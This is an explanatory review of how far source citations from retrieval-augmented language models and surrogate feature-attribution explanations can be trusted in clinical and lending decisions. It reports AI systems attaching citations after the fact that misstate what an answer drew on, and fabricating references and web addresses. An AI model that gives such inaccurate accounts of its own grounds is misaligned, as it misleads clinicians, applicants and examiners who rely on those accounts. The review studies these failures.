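# Source Citations and Surrogate Explanations of AI Outputs: Their Reliability in High-Stakes Decisions

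## Two kinds of account that accompany an AI output

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems deliver an account of an output along with the output. A system that answers questions in prose may attach citations, which link sentences to documents. A system that scores people may attach a short list of the factors that raised or lowered the score. Professionals consult these accounts when deciding whether to act, and examiners consult them when checking a system. The person affected by the decision may get no other reason for it. Citations and factor lists come from quite different methods, but either can look reasonable and still misdescribe how the system arrived at its output.

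### A clinician's question and a loan refusal

A clinician wants to prescribe fluconazole, an antifungal drug, to a patient who already takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. She asks a clinical search tool whether the two interact. The tool answers that fluconazole raises the risk of bleeding by slowing the breakdown of warfarin, and it advises closer monitoring. A numbered citation follows each sentence of the answer.

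This is now ordinary practice. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports on a study in the medical journal JAMA of 271 million queries to OpenEvidence, a commercial tool of this type. OpenEvidence's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The company supplied the data, and three of the study's co-authors work there. About 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics, which means many users are asking about subjects where they would struggle to judge an answer without its sources.

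The tool runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer piece by piece. The network's weights, which are numbers, hold the results of training. The model's parametric memory is whatever it can state from those weights alone, with no document supplied.

Retrieval gives a language model a second source of information. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this method, usually shortened to RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For every question, the system computed a vector, selected the few passages that matched it best, and added them to the model's input with the question. A clinical tool does much the same with medical journals and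 guidelines.

A RAG system still uses its parametric memory, the knowledge stored in its weights, when it has retrieved passages to draw on. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained it. A system that could only copy from documents would have scored zero. When the system wrote about Hemingway, it stopped relying on any particular document once it had produced the opening of a book title. The same kind of language model without retrieval could complete "The Sun Also Rises" from its first two words. A sentence from a RAG system may therefore come from the passages, the weights, or both, and it looks the same in each case. The citation marker is produced separately, and some systems add it only after generating the answer.

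In the second case, which involves no documents, a man applies for a loan. The bank's scoring model estimates his chance of default at 21%, against 8% for the average applicant, and the bank refuses him. The model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, here "likely to repay" and "likely to default". Its features are the pieces of information it takes in. The refusal comes with a list of weighted features: debt relative to income added 9 percentage points, a missed payment two years ago added 6, and eleven years at the same address subtracted 2. Together they account for the 13-point difference between him and the average applicant. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, present accounts of the same form for individual patients, with age and blood pressure in place of debts. Such a list is called a feature attribution.

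Nobody reads these numbers directly from the model, because it is a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses that term for a model whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand, or whose owner keeps them secret. Anyone with access can still query the model. The usual approach is perturbation, in which an analyst changes the applicant's data slightly, records how the score changes, and repeats this many times. The analyst then fits a simple model to the results and uses its parameters as the explanation. This simple model is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the original on a stated set of inputs. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods of this kind.

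### Three questions about one answer

People who ask whether an AI output "checks out" may be asking whether the output is right, whether the account offers good grounds for it, or whether the account describes how the model reached it. The clinician's case shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. Throughout the table, fluconazole and warfarin do interact seriously, but the route to the answer on her screen varies.

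| What happened | Is the answer right? | Does the cited passage support it? | Did the passage influence it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model took the interaction from the cited guideline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model produced the interaction from parametric memory, then attached a guideline that agrees | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model produced it from parametric memory, then attached a passage that names both drugs but no interaction | Yes | No | No |
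| The model repeated a cited passage that wrongly rates the interaction as minor | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model took a finding about a different antifungal from the cited passage and carried it over to fluconazole | Yes, by luck | No | Yes |

The clinician cannot tell whether the model drew its answer from the guideline or would have given it anyway, because the words and citation are the same in both cases. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have used the document, or it may have already had the answer and found a document to match, which they call post-rationalization. They also distinguish citation correctness, which requires only that the passage supports the claim, from citation faithfulness, which requires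 that the passage both supports the claim and had a causal influence on it. By that definition, the citation of the borrowed finding about another antifungal is not faithful, because the passage influenced the answer but does not support it.

A working AI system can cite a passage that merely shares some words with its claim. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) produced this error with very little effort in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode unrelated to the film and asked again. The model still answered correctly but cited the television episode, even though the Ledger article was still in the input.

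Wrong answers with supporting citations are less unusual. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven early evaluations, found that the tool avoided invented citations but made errors of interpretation even when its citations were accurate. Reference works also sometimes disagree. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* checked the same 130 prescriptions against several interaction databases. One rated 343 interactions as major and another rated 64. A tool could cite either database accurately, but for many pairs of drugs, the clinician would get conflicting advice about how serious the interaction is, depending on which database the tool cited.

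Each question needs a different test. To test the answer, an evaluator compares it with an independent reference, where one exists. To test the grounds, a person reads the passage, or a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text implies another, checks whether the passage entails the claim. Neither test shows whether the passage influenced the answer. To find that out, the tester has to intervene, for instance by altering or removing the passage and rerunning the model that produced the answer.

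Researchers often grade automatic checks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a detector that gives every citation a suspicion score, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad citation scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Three bad citations and four good ones make twelve pairs of one bad and one good, and a detector that orders nine of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare bad citations are, so a detector with a respectable AUROC may still raise mostly false alarms where nearly all citations are good.

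Existing evaluations tend to cover only the answer and the grounds. *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* assessed separately whether AI tools recognised a drug interaction, explained its mechanism correctly, and gave references that were real and current. This division is sensible, but none of the three assessments shows whether the references affected the answer. Marketing further blurs the distinction between grounds and influence. A feature that OpenEvidence launched in July 2026 grades each paper in an answer from A to D for the strength of its evidence, as TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* describes. The grade concerns only the grounds, but the company's statement that month refers to evidence "cited in and used to inform" the answer (OpenEvidence, 2026). That is a claim about influence,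 which a grade of a paper's quality cannot establish.

The same questions apply to the loan, but nobody finds out whether the refusal was right, because the man never gets the money and so never has the chance to repay it. That leaves the grounds and the process, and an accurate description of the model may expose bad grounds. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a medical risk model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma did have fewer complications, but only because hospitals treated them aggressively. A feature list that showed asthma lowering the score would have described the model accurately while giving a terrible reason to send a patient home. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives another example, a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanation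 showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that listed sensible theological words instead would have hidden the fault.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the plausibility of an explanation, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off than with no explanation, because it gives her a false reason to trust the prediction.

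Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness cannot be measured by asking experts whether explanations look right. People want an explanation because they do not understand the model, so they cannot check the explanation against how the model works. They compare it instead with their own idea of how the decision ought to go, which measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg reject answer keys written by humans for the same reason, since a model may reach a decision by a route that no human would take, and a faithful explanation has to describe that route.

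Checking whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without it does not show whether the explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and their performance improves, even though none of the highlights describe what the model did.

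The argument still leaves people some role in evaluating explanations. A loan officer who knows that the model never receives an applicant's postcode can reject an explanation that lists the postcode, without understanding anything else about the model. Such partial knowledge can refute an explanation, though it cannot confirm one. People can also take part in experiments. In a test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, participants see an input and its explanation and try to predict the model's decision. The test measures how well their predictions match the model's decisions, not what they think of the explanation.

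There is some evidence that models that write more plausible explanations also write more faithful ones. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared a causal measure of faithfulness with plausibility scores and found a positive correlation on two datasets. The plausibility scores came from another language model, GPT-4o, and the paper includes a caution about its small sample. Because the comparison was between models, the correlation offers little help to a clinician or loan applicant who needs to know whether one particular explanation is faithful.

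Faithfulness also has no agreed measure. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly in a form that would show whether an explanation is faithful, so they use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it treats their validation as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will be wrong somewhere, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They therefore ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and range of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

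### When a decision is high-stakes

How reliable an account needs to be depends on what happens when it is wrong. As a working definition rather than a legal one, a decision is high-stakes when it seriously affects a person, an error is hard to reverse, and someone has to answer for it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* makes a similar distinction based on tolerance for error. Machine learning developed on tasks like handwriting recognition and online advertising, where some mistakes are tolerable, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one false positive or false negative may be unacceptable.

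Both running cases meet the conditions. Correcting the clinic's records later does not help a patient who has bled into the brain, and the clinician who signed the prescription has to justify it. The refused applicant may lose the house to another buyer before anyone reviews his file. A wrong refusal also leaves no trace, because the bank has no record of which refused loans would have been repaid. The clinician and the bank need different things from the account, though. The clinician can defend a prescription with a sound guideline, whether or not the model used it. When the bank tells the applicant why its model refused him, it is making a statement about the model, and that statement is false if the list of reasons is unfaithful, even if the refusal was prudent.

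Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations fitted to black boxes, like the bank's, are likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should instead build models whose workings people can follow from the start. This is feasible for a credit score with a few dozen features. Jacovi and Goldberg warn, however, that claims of inherent interpretability also need testing, since there are doubts about whether several designs with that label are faithful. The clinician will go on working with a black box and its citations, because at present no simple, readable model can take a free-text question about two drugs and write an answer from the medical literature.

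## How a retrieval-augmented system attaches citations

When the clinician asks about fluconazole and warfarin, a RAG system runs several programs before showing her an answer with numbered citations. The language model runs late in this sequence, after earlier steps have selected the few passages it can use.

### From the question to the citation marker

Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits every document into short passages. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a short passage is easier to match to a question than a whole article. Wallat and colleagues built a typical pipeline over Wikipedia, using passages of 100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). They put the page title at the start of each passage, which helps with sentences such as "it slows the breakdown of the drug" that mean little on their own. Splitting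 can still separate a guideline's warning from its exception, and the system may then retrieve and cite only the warning.

When the question arrives, a search program ranks the passages. Wallat and colleagues used BM25, an old formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. It gives rare words more weight than common ones, adds less for each repetition of a word, and lowers the scores of long passages. "Fluconazole" and "warfarin" are rare words, so BM25 should handle this question well, but it would miss a passage that mentions only the two drugs' classes, "azole antifungals" and "vitamin K antagonists". The alternative is to compare embeddings, which are vectors like those Lewis and colleagues computed for their Wikipedia passages. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings even when their wording differs. But a passage about a different antifungal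 may also score highly.

A slower, more thorough program, the reranker, then reorders the shortlist. Wallat and colleagues took the top 30 passages from BM25, reranked them with ColBERT, and kept the best five. ColBERT stores a vector for every token instead of one for the whole passage. It matches each token in the question to the most similar token in the passage, then adds up these similarities to score the passage. A guideline ranked sixth never reaches the model, so it can affect the answer only if the model learned it in training.

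Software then pastes the surviving passages into the model's input along with the question and instructions. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) numbers each passage, adds its title, and instructs the model to cite at least one passage in every sentence. When a sentence comes from parametric memory, the model must either cite a passage it didn't draw on or break the rule.

The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the instructions, the passages, the question and the answer so far. It writes citation markers such as "[2]" in the same way, and ordinary software later turns them into links. This process doesn't record which passage made which word more likely.

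### When the source enters

In some systems, the model first answers the clinician's question from what it learned in training, and the system then searches for a document that supports the answer. The document was not in the model's input, so the retrieved copy cannot have influenced the answer. The model may have seen the same document in training, but the search cannot show whether it did.

Other systems retrieve passages, have the model write an uncited answer with those passages in its input, and match sources to sentences in a separate step. The passages may well have shaped the answer, but the matching program compares them only with the finished text. If two of the five passages describe the interaction, the model may have relied on the guideline while the matching program gives the clinician a review article whose wording is closer to the answer.

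Wallat and colleagues call both designs unfaithful by design. That is a little strong for the second if it means that every citation misstates the origin of its claim. A matching program will sometimes pick the passage that the model used, but it has no information that would let it do so reliably.

The remaining option is for the model to write the answer and its citations together. Wallat and colleagues say that such citations may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be. One reason is that a citation marker usually follows its claim, so the model has already written the claim when it adds the marker. It can then choose a citation number by comparing the claim with the passages, much as a separate matching program would.

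Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG, shows how blurred these categories can get. Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r-plus*, the model's documentation page, sets out a default procedure with four steps:

1. The model lists the documents that are relevant to the question.
2. It lists the documents that a good answer should cite.
3. It writes a complete answer without citations.
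4. It writes the answer again, with markers around the words that come from each document.

The procedure can make quite fine distinctions. In the page's example, someone asks which penguin is the biggest. One document says that emperor penguins are the tallest, and another says that they live only in Antarctica. The uncited answer calls the emperor penguin "the tallest or biggest penguin in the world". In the cited version, the markers enclose "tallest" but not "or biggest", which neither document supports.

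Wallat and colleagues count this as direct citation because the model produces the citations itself. The documents are in its input throughout, and it lists the ones to cite before it answers. But it then drafts the whole answer before adding any citation markers, and nothing forces it to base that answer on the documents it listed. Cohere Labs also offers a fast mode, which skips the uncited draft but makes the citations somewhat less accurate.

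### Comparing citation during and after generation

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, for nearly all the methods. Two of the datasets contain general questions, with short source texts in ALCE and long ones in LongBench-Cite. The task in REASONS is to supply the references behind sentences in scientific papers, and in FEVER it is to supply evidence about factual claims.

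Saxena and colleagues scored citations against each dataset's list of correct sources. Precision is the share of the system's citations that appear on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the system cites. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. They call it "citation correctness", but it measures agreement with the list, which is not quite the same as whether each cited passage supports its claim. They also report coverage, which they define as the proportion of the listed citations present in the response.

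The table gives their results for the most elaborate method of each type. The generation-time method prompts the model to reason step by step as it cites. The post-hoc method, CEG, retrieves evidence for a draft and checks it over several rounds. Each cell shows the generation-time figure first, then the post-hoc figure.

| Dataset | Coverage (%) | F1 (%) | Precision (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
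| ALCE | 37.2 / 74.8 | 20.5 / 42.2 | 23.9 / 62.6 |
| LongBench-Cite | 65.2 / 78.2 | 12.1 / 11.5 | 15.5 / 43.5 |
| REASONS | 97.0 / 98.9 | 27.2 / 25.9 | 24.4 / 24.1 |
| FEVER | 27.2 / 74.4 | 93.7 / 76.6 | 100.0 / 82.7 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that post-hoc citation gives broader coverage, while generation-time citation gives greater precision at the cost of coverage and speed. The claim about coverage holds on all four datasets. The claim about precision rests on FEVER, since post-hoc precision was far higher on ALCE and LongBench-Cite and about equal on REASONS. (Their text also gives the post-hoc F1 on FEVER as 75%, but the precision and recall in their own table work out to 76.6%.)

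These two methods differ in much more than timing, so it is fairer to compare the plain RAG versions of each approach. Post-hoc citation again had higher coverage on every dataset. Generation-time citation had higher F1 on three of the four, by about 10 points on FEVER, 7 on LongBench-Cite and 1 on REASONS. These results are better evidence of a trade-off than those for the elaborate methods, though they still come from one small model.

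It is also unclear what the coverage figures mean. Coverage is defined almost identically to recall, yet the step-by-step method scored 88.1% for recall and 27.2% for coverage on FEVER. The claim that retrieval improves citations across all datasets has a large exception on ALCE, where the F1 of post-hoc citation was 88.1% without the retrieval step and 34.0% with it.

Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with post-hoc citation in high-stakes applications. Their human graders found its answers fully supported more often, 78% of the time compared with 69%. That is reasonable advice for a clinician who wants sources she can read and rely on. But none of the measures assesses whether the sources influenced the answer. Post-hoc citation would be a worse choice for an examiner who needs to know what the model relied on, because it cannot provide that information.

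### Repairing citations

Developers can also correct citations after the model has written them. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) audited a RAG product and examined the facts that the cited sources did not support. For one of their models, about 80% of these facts appeared in another document that the system had retrieved and given to the model.

Their repair works on the answer as the model produces it. It splits the text at the citation markers, so that each piece contains a claim and its citations, and then scores every retrieved document for similarity to the claim. If the claim had two citations, it replaces them with citations to the two highest-scoring documents.

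Maheshwari and colleagues tried several similarity scores. The simplest counts the words that the claim and the document share. A better version combines that count, weighted 0.8, with how well the document matched the user's original question, weighted 0.2. A third compares embeddings token by token, as ColBERT does, by finding the best match in the document for each token of the claim and averaging the results. This helped little without further training, but it worked well after the researchers trained it on pairs of documents, one that supported a claim and one that did not.

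Human auditors graded the results on 50 questions. For the smallest of three proprietary models, both the weighted word count and the trained version raised the share of correctly cited facts by about 14% relative to the unrepaired answers. Another model started with 14.9% more correctly cited facts than the smallest one, but the weighted word count made it worse, cutting its lead to 10.7%. A repair can replace good citations as well as bad ones, so a developer has to test it on the model in use.

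When the repair works, it improves citation correctness. In the clinician's case, it might replace a passage that merely names both drugs with the guideline that describes their interaction. This helps her, but the model had already written the claim, so the repair cannot make the guideline its source. Maheshwari and colleagues describe the misattributed facts as cases where the model failed to cite the document from which it generated the fact. But their audit shows only that one of the retrieved documents contained the fact, and the model could have recalled it from training instead. The method also returns as many citations as it receives, so a claim that no document supports still has a citation.

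In VeriCite, a language model first writes a cited answer. A natural language inference (NLI) model then tests whether the cited passages entail each statement, and the system drops statements that fail. Next, the language model judges which passages are useful and answers the question again from each useful passage separately. After another entailment check, software attaches the passage's number to each remaining statement. Finally, the language model merges the statements from both rounds into one answer.

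Qian and colleagues tested the entailment check by removing it. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, with Llama-3-8B as the model, citation F1 fell from 77.7 to 68.9, while answer correctness stayed at 41.6. Answering from one passage at a time may also help the citation reflect where a statement actually came from, because the input contains no other passage. But the model can still draw on parametric memory, and an entailment check would pass any recalled statement that the passage happens to support.

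### How one model decides whether to cite

The methods above all work on text a model has already produced. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the components that determine whether a citation follows an answer. Such a model is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. The numbers these components output for a given input are called activations.

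Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. They ran each question twice. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", one run included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other included an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. They instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. They selected questions where, after answering, the model favoured an opening bracket in the first run and a full stop in the second.

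They measured this preference as the model's raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. The effect of a patch from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is then

effect = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the preference is +4 with the relevant sentence and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one activation from the first case into the second raises the −2 to +1, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5, so this activation alone restored half the difference.

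No single component controlled citation. Corrupting one attention head in the middle of the model removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring any single head typically recovered only 10–30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must hold at once before the model cites, which would make the behaviour easy to disrupt and hard to induce.

One of those conditions appears to be a match between names. An MLP in the first layer modifies the activations for "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reaches the position of "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, swapping the activation at that one position was enough to break or restore the citation. The model seems to carry forward a signal that the name in the question also appears in the document and to rely heavily on that signal when citing, which Van Dort and Heuss call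 a shallow heuristic.

However, checking for a shared name was nearly enough to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones in this experiment, because the irrelevant documents were randomly chosen sentences that would rarely concern the subject of the question. A sentence that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test. The heuristic also does not by itself show that the model ignored the document's content, since noticing that a document concerns Uganda is a sensible first step towards using it.

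The result for the answer token is more directly relevant to faithfulness. If the model cites a document because it took "Kampala" from there, the activations at "Kampala" should be among the most important for the citation. They contributed to it but were not among the most important. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a process running alongside the one that produces the answer may determine whether the model cites a document. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot say how much the two processes overlap.

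They then tested whether changing the components they had found would change the citations. Multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of the components that citation depends on by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 spurious citations and slightly reduced factual accuracy. Perhaps the most worrying finding is that a model can start citing a document without any visible change in its answer.

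The same components had some effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. To pass the strict test, the model must cite every required document and no others. Amplifying the components by a factor of 1.2 raised the pass rate over 6,808 questions from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some failures were only formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number.

These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters. The components were identified using short factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with a single document. A clinical question with five overlapping passages is very different. Van Dort and Heuss leave open whether larger models, or models trained specifically for RAG, cite in the same way.

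### Citation features in current products

Developers' documentation partly shows how commercial systems cite. Cohere's *RAG Citations*, which covers a model from May 2026, describes the same choice that Command R+ offered. In the default "accurate" mode, the model finishes its response before it provides citations for particular segments. In "fast" mode, it writes citations inline, which Cohere says appear "at the exact moment the model uses a particular piece of external context". Cohere gives no evidence for this, and the Llama experiments are a reason to doubt that citing a document coincides with using it.

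Anthropic splits the supplied documents into sentences and passes them to its Claude models with the question. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the model writes its citations in a standard format, which software converts into quoted text and a location. In *Citations*, Anthropic guarantees that these pointers are valid and reports that the feature is better at citing the most relevant quotes than prompting alone. The guarantee means that a citation cannot point to a document nobody supplied, but it can still point to a real sentence that doesn't support the claim.

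OpenAI publishes prompt wording that developers can use to make a model write citation markers with reference codes and optional line numbers. Under the default wording, the model should put citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long, so readers may not be able to tell which claims a marker covers. For web search, OpenAI returns the address, title and location of each cited source along with the answer. xAI similarly supplies the address and the exact position of each citation in the text. Microsoft states that its web search tool retrieves information before the model generates its output, so the sources could at least influence the answer.

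These descriptions cover formats, pointers and sometimes the order of steps, but not how a model selects one source over another or how its training shaped that choice. A developer who uses Cohere's default mode knows that the model adds citations after writing the answer, but a clinician reading that answer would know this only if the developer told her.

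## Whether the cited source exists and supports the claim

A clinician can check a citation without access to the model by opening the document, if it exists, and looking for the claim. Researchers can do the same on a large scale, so they have measured citation correctness many times. Their headline failure rates range from about 3% to 96%, partly because some studies count links, some sentences, and some whole answers.

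### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose the clinical tool writes, "Fluconazole strengthens the effect of warfarin, so check the patient's INR within a week," and cites one source. The INR is a blood test that measures how slowly blood clots.

A cited source may not exist. *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 cited a 2017 article on prostate cancer imaging. The citation had a plausible title, a named author and a real journal, but the evaluators could not find the article when they searched for it.

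The source may exist but not support the sentence. The link might open a trial of fluconazole for fungal infections that never mentions warfarin. Or the source may support only part of the sentence. It might confirm the interaction but not say when to do the blood test. Partial support is easy to miss because a clinician who skims the article will see both drugs and the word "interaction", even though the article doesn't support the instruction she is about to follow.

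Finally, the source may fully support the claim and still be a poor basis for treatment. It could be a guideline that a newer one has replaced, a study of a single dose when her patient needs a month of treatment, or an anonymous web page. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's context and intended action. Citation correctness, as defined earlier, covers only existence and support, so a tool that always cites outdated guidelines accurately would get a perfect score.

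Real citations do not always fit these categories. *Prompt matters* (2024), an evaluation of chatbot answers about a urological condition, allowed for cases where a link led to a different source from the one named, but that source still contained the information. *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations* (2025) found that Gemini had cited a knee surgery paper for a statement that the paper gave only as its hypothesis. The evaluators judged that the paper's results supported the statement anyway. An automatic check would probably have passed this citation because the words appeared in the paper.

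### Scoring an answer with five citations

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard human test, called attribution to identified sources. A grader first decides whether a statement is clear enough to assess in its context, and then whether a reader could fairly say "According to this source," followed by the statement. The test does not measure whether the source is right.

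ALCE, one of the datasets in the comparison of citation methods above, has its own measures of whether the sources support the claims. The precision and recall figures in that comparison do not measure this. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced the ALCE measures in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*.

- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence without a citation scores zero.
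- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that contribute to a fully supported sentence. A citation fails if its sentence lacks full support. It also fails if it cannot support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it just as well without it.

Here is a four-sentence answer with five citations, labelled A to E.

| Sentence | What the cited sources contain | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
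| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluconazole strengthens the effect of warfarin. | A states this. | Yes | A |
| It blocks an enzyme that breaks warfarin down. | B states this. C concerns a different antifungal. | Yes | B |
| Check the INR within a week. | D advises closer monitoring but gives no timing. | No | None |
| The patient may need a lower dose of warfarin. | E states this. | Yes | E |

Recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. If a study passes an answer only when every sentence has support, this answer fails. A system that always answered like this would therefore have a failure rate of 25% if the study counts sentences, 40% if it counts citations, and 100% if it counts answers.

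Each measure has a weakness that the other partly covers. If the tool dropped citations C and D, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 75%, but the clinician would learn nothing more. Source D, which half supports its sentence, scores the same as an irrelevant source. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (2026) avoids this problem by having two reviewers grade each source as fully, partially or not supporting its claims, with a separate grade for the source's quality.

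### How closely automatic checks match human judgement

Human graders are slow, so most large studies automate this step. ALCE uses an NLI model to check entailment for both of its measures. The alternative is a model judge, a general-purpose language model that grades each citation from written instructions and can apply finer categories than "supported" and "unsupported".

These methods tend to err in different ways. Suppose a guideline warns about "azole antifungals" and warfarin. A pharmacist knows that fluconazole is an azole and would accept the guideline as support for a claim about fluconazole, but an NLI model might reject it because the passage never names the drug. A model judge is more likely to make the connection, but it can also accept a true claim that appears nowhere in the passage because it learned the fact in training. Both methods depend on receiving the right text. If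 software loses a table when converting a PDF, a claim supported by that table will look unsupported. Neither method shows whether the model that wrote the answer used the source.

Researchers usually report how well an automatic check agrees with people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a checker and a human agree on 90% of citations and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Gao and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.698 for citation recall and 0.525 for citation precision. They noted that their NLI model could not detect partial support, so it gave lower precision scores than human graders did.

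Newer judges seem to do better. In *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini's judgments of 200 citations had a kappa of 0.858 against the majority view of three people. The paper compares this with ALCE's kappa of 0.525, but that is the weaker of ALCE's two results, and the grading tasks were different.

Even modest error rates in a judge can distort a study's result. If 100 of 1,000 citations are bad, a judge that misses 10% of the bad ones and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones will catch 90 bad citations and fail 45 good ones. The study would then report a failure rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 10%, and a third of the citations flagged as bad would be good.

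Checking whether a model cites the same source as a human author is not a reliable substitute for checking whether the source supports the claim, because a different source can also support it. On a set of scientific passages, the system presented in *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) matched the human choice 68.1% of the time, and people matched it only 69.2% of the time. The system also found valid alternatives to the original citations.

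### Whether retrieval stops invented sources

Developers argue, with good reason, that retrieval reduces fabrication. Without it, a model has to compose references from what it learned in training, and it can easily attribute a nonexistent article to a real journal. With retrieval, software can copy titles and addresses from real documents, which allows Anthropic to guarantee valid pointers.

In older tests without retrieval, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, according to *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). Lawyers have faced sanctions for citing invented sources in briefs. By contrast, the review of OpenEvidence discussed earlier found that the tool avoided invented citations.

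Systems that search the open web do less well. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether the web addresses in AI answers worked. Their software requested each page and, if the address returned an error or failed to connect, searched for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead address as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not.

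The table shows results for five of the ten systems compared on a set of research questions. Two of the five are research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The percentages are shares of the web addresses each system cited.

| System | Addresses checked | Dead | Dead with no archived copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
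| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent web addresses more often than models that run a simple search, 10.7% of the time compared with 4.8%. But the agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. Google's agent cited about 113 addresses per question, so its 13.3% rate means a typical report had around 15 apparently invented addresses, compared with one or two for OpenAI's agent. Both agents date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

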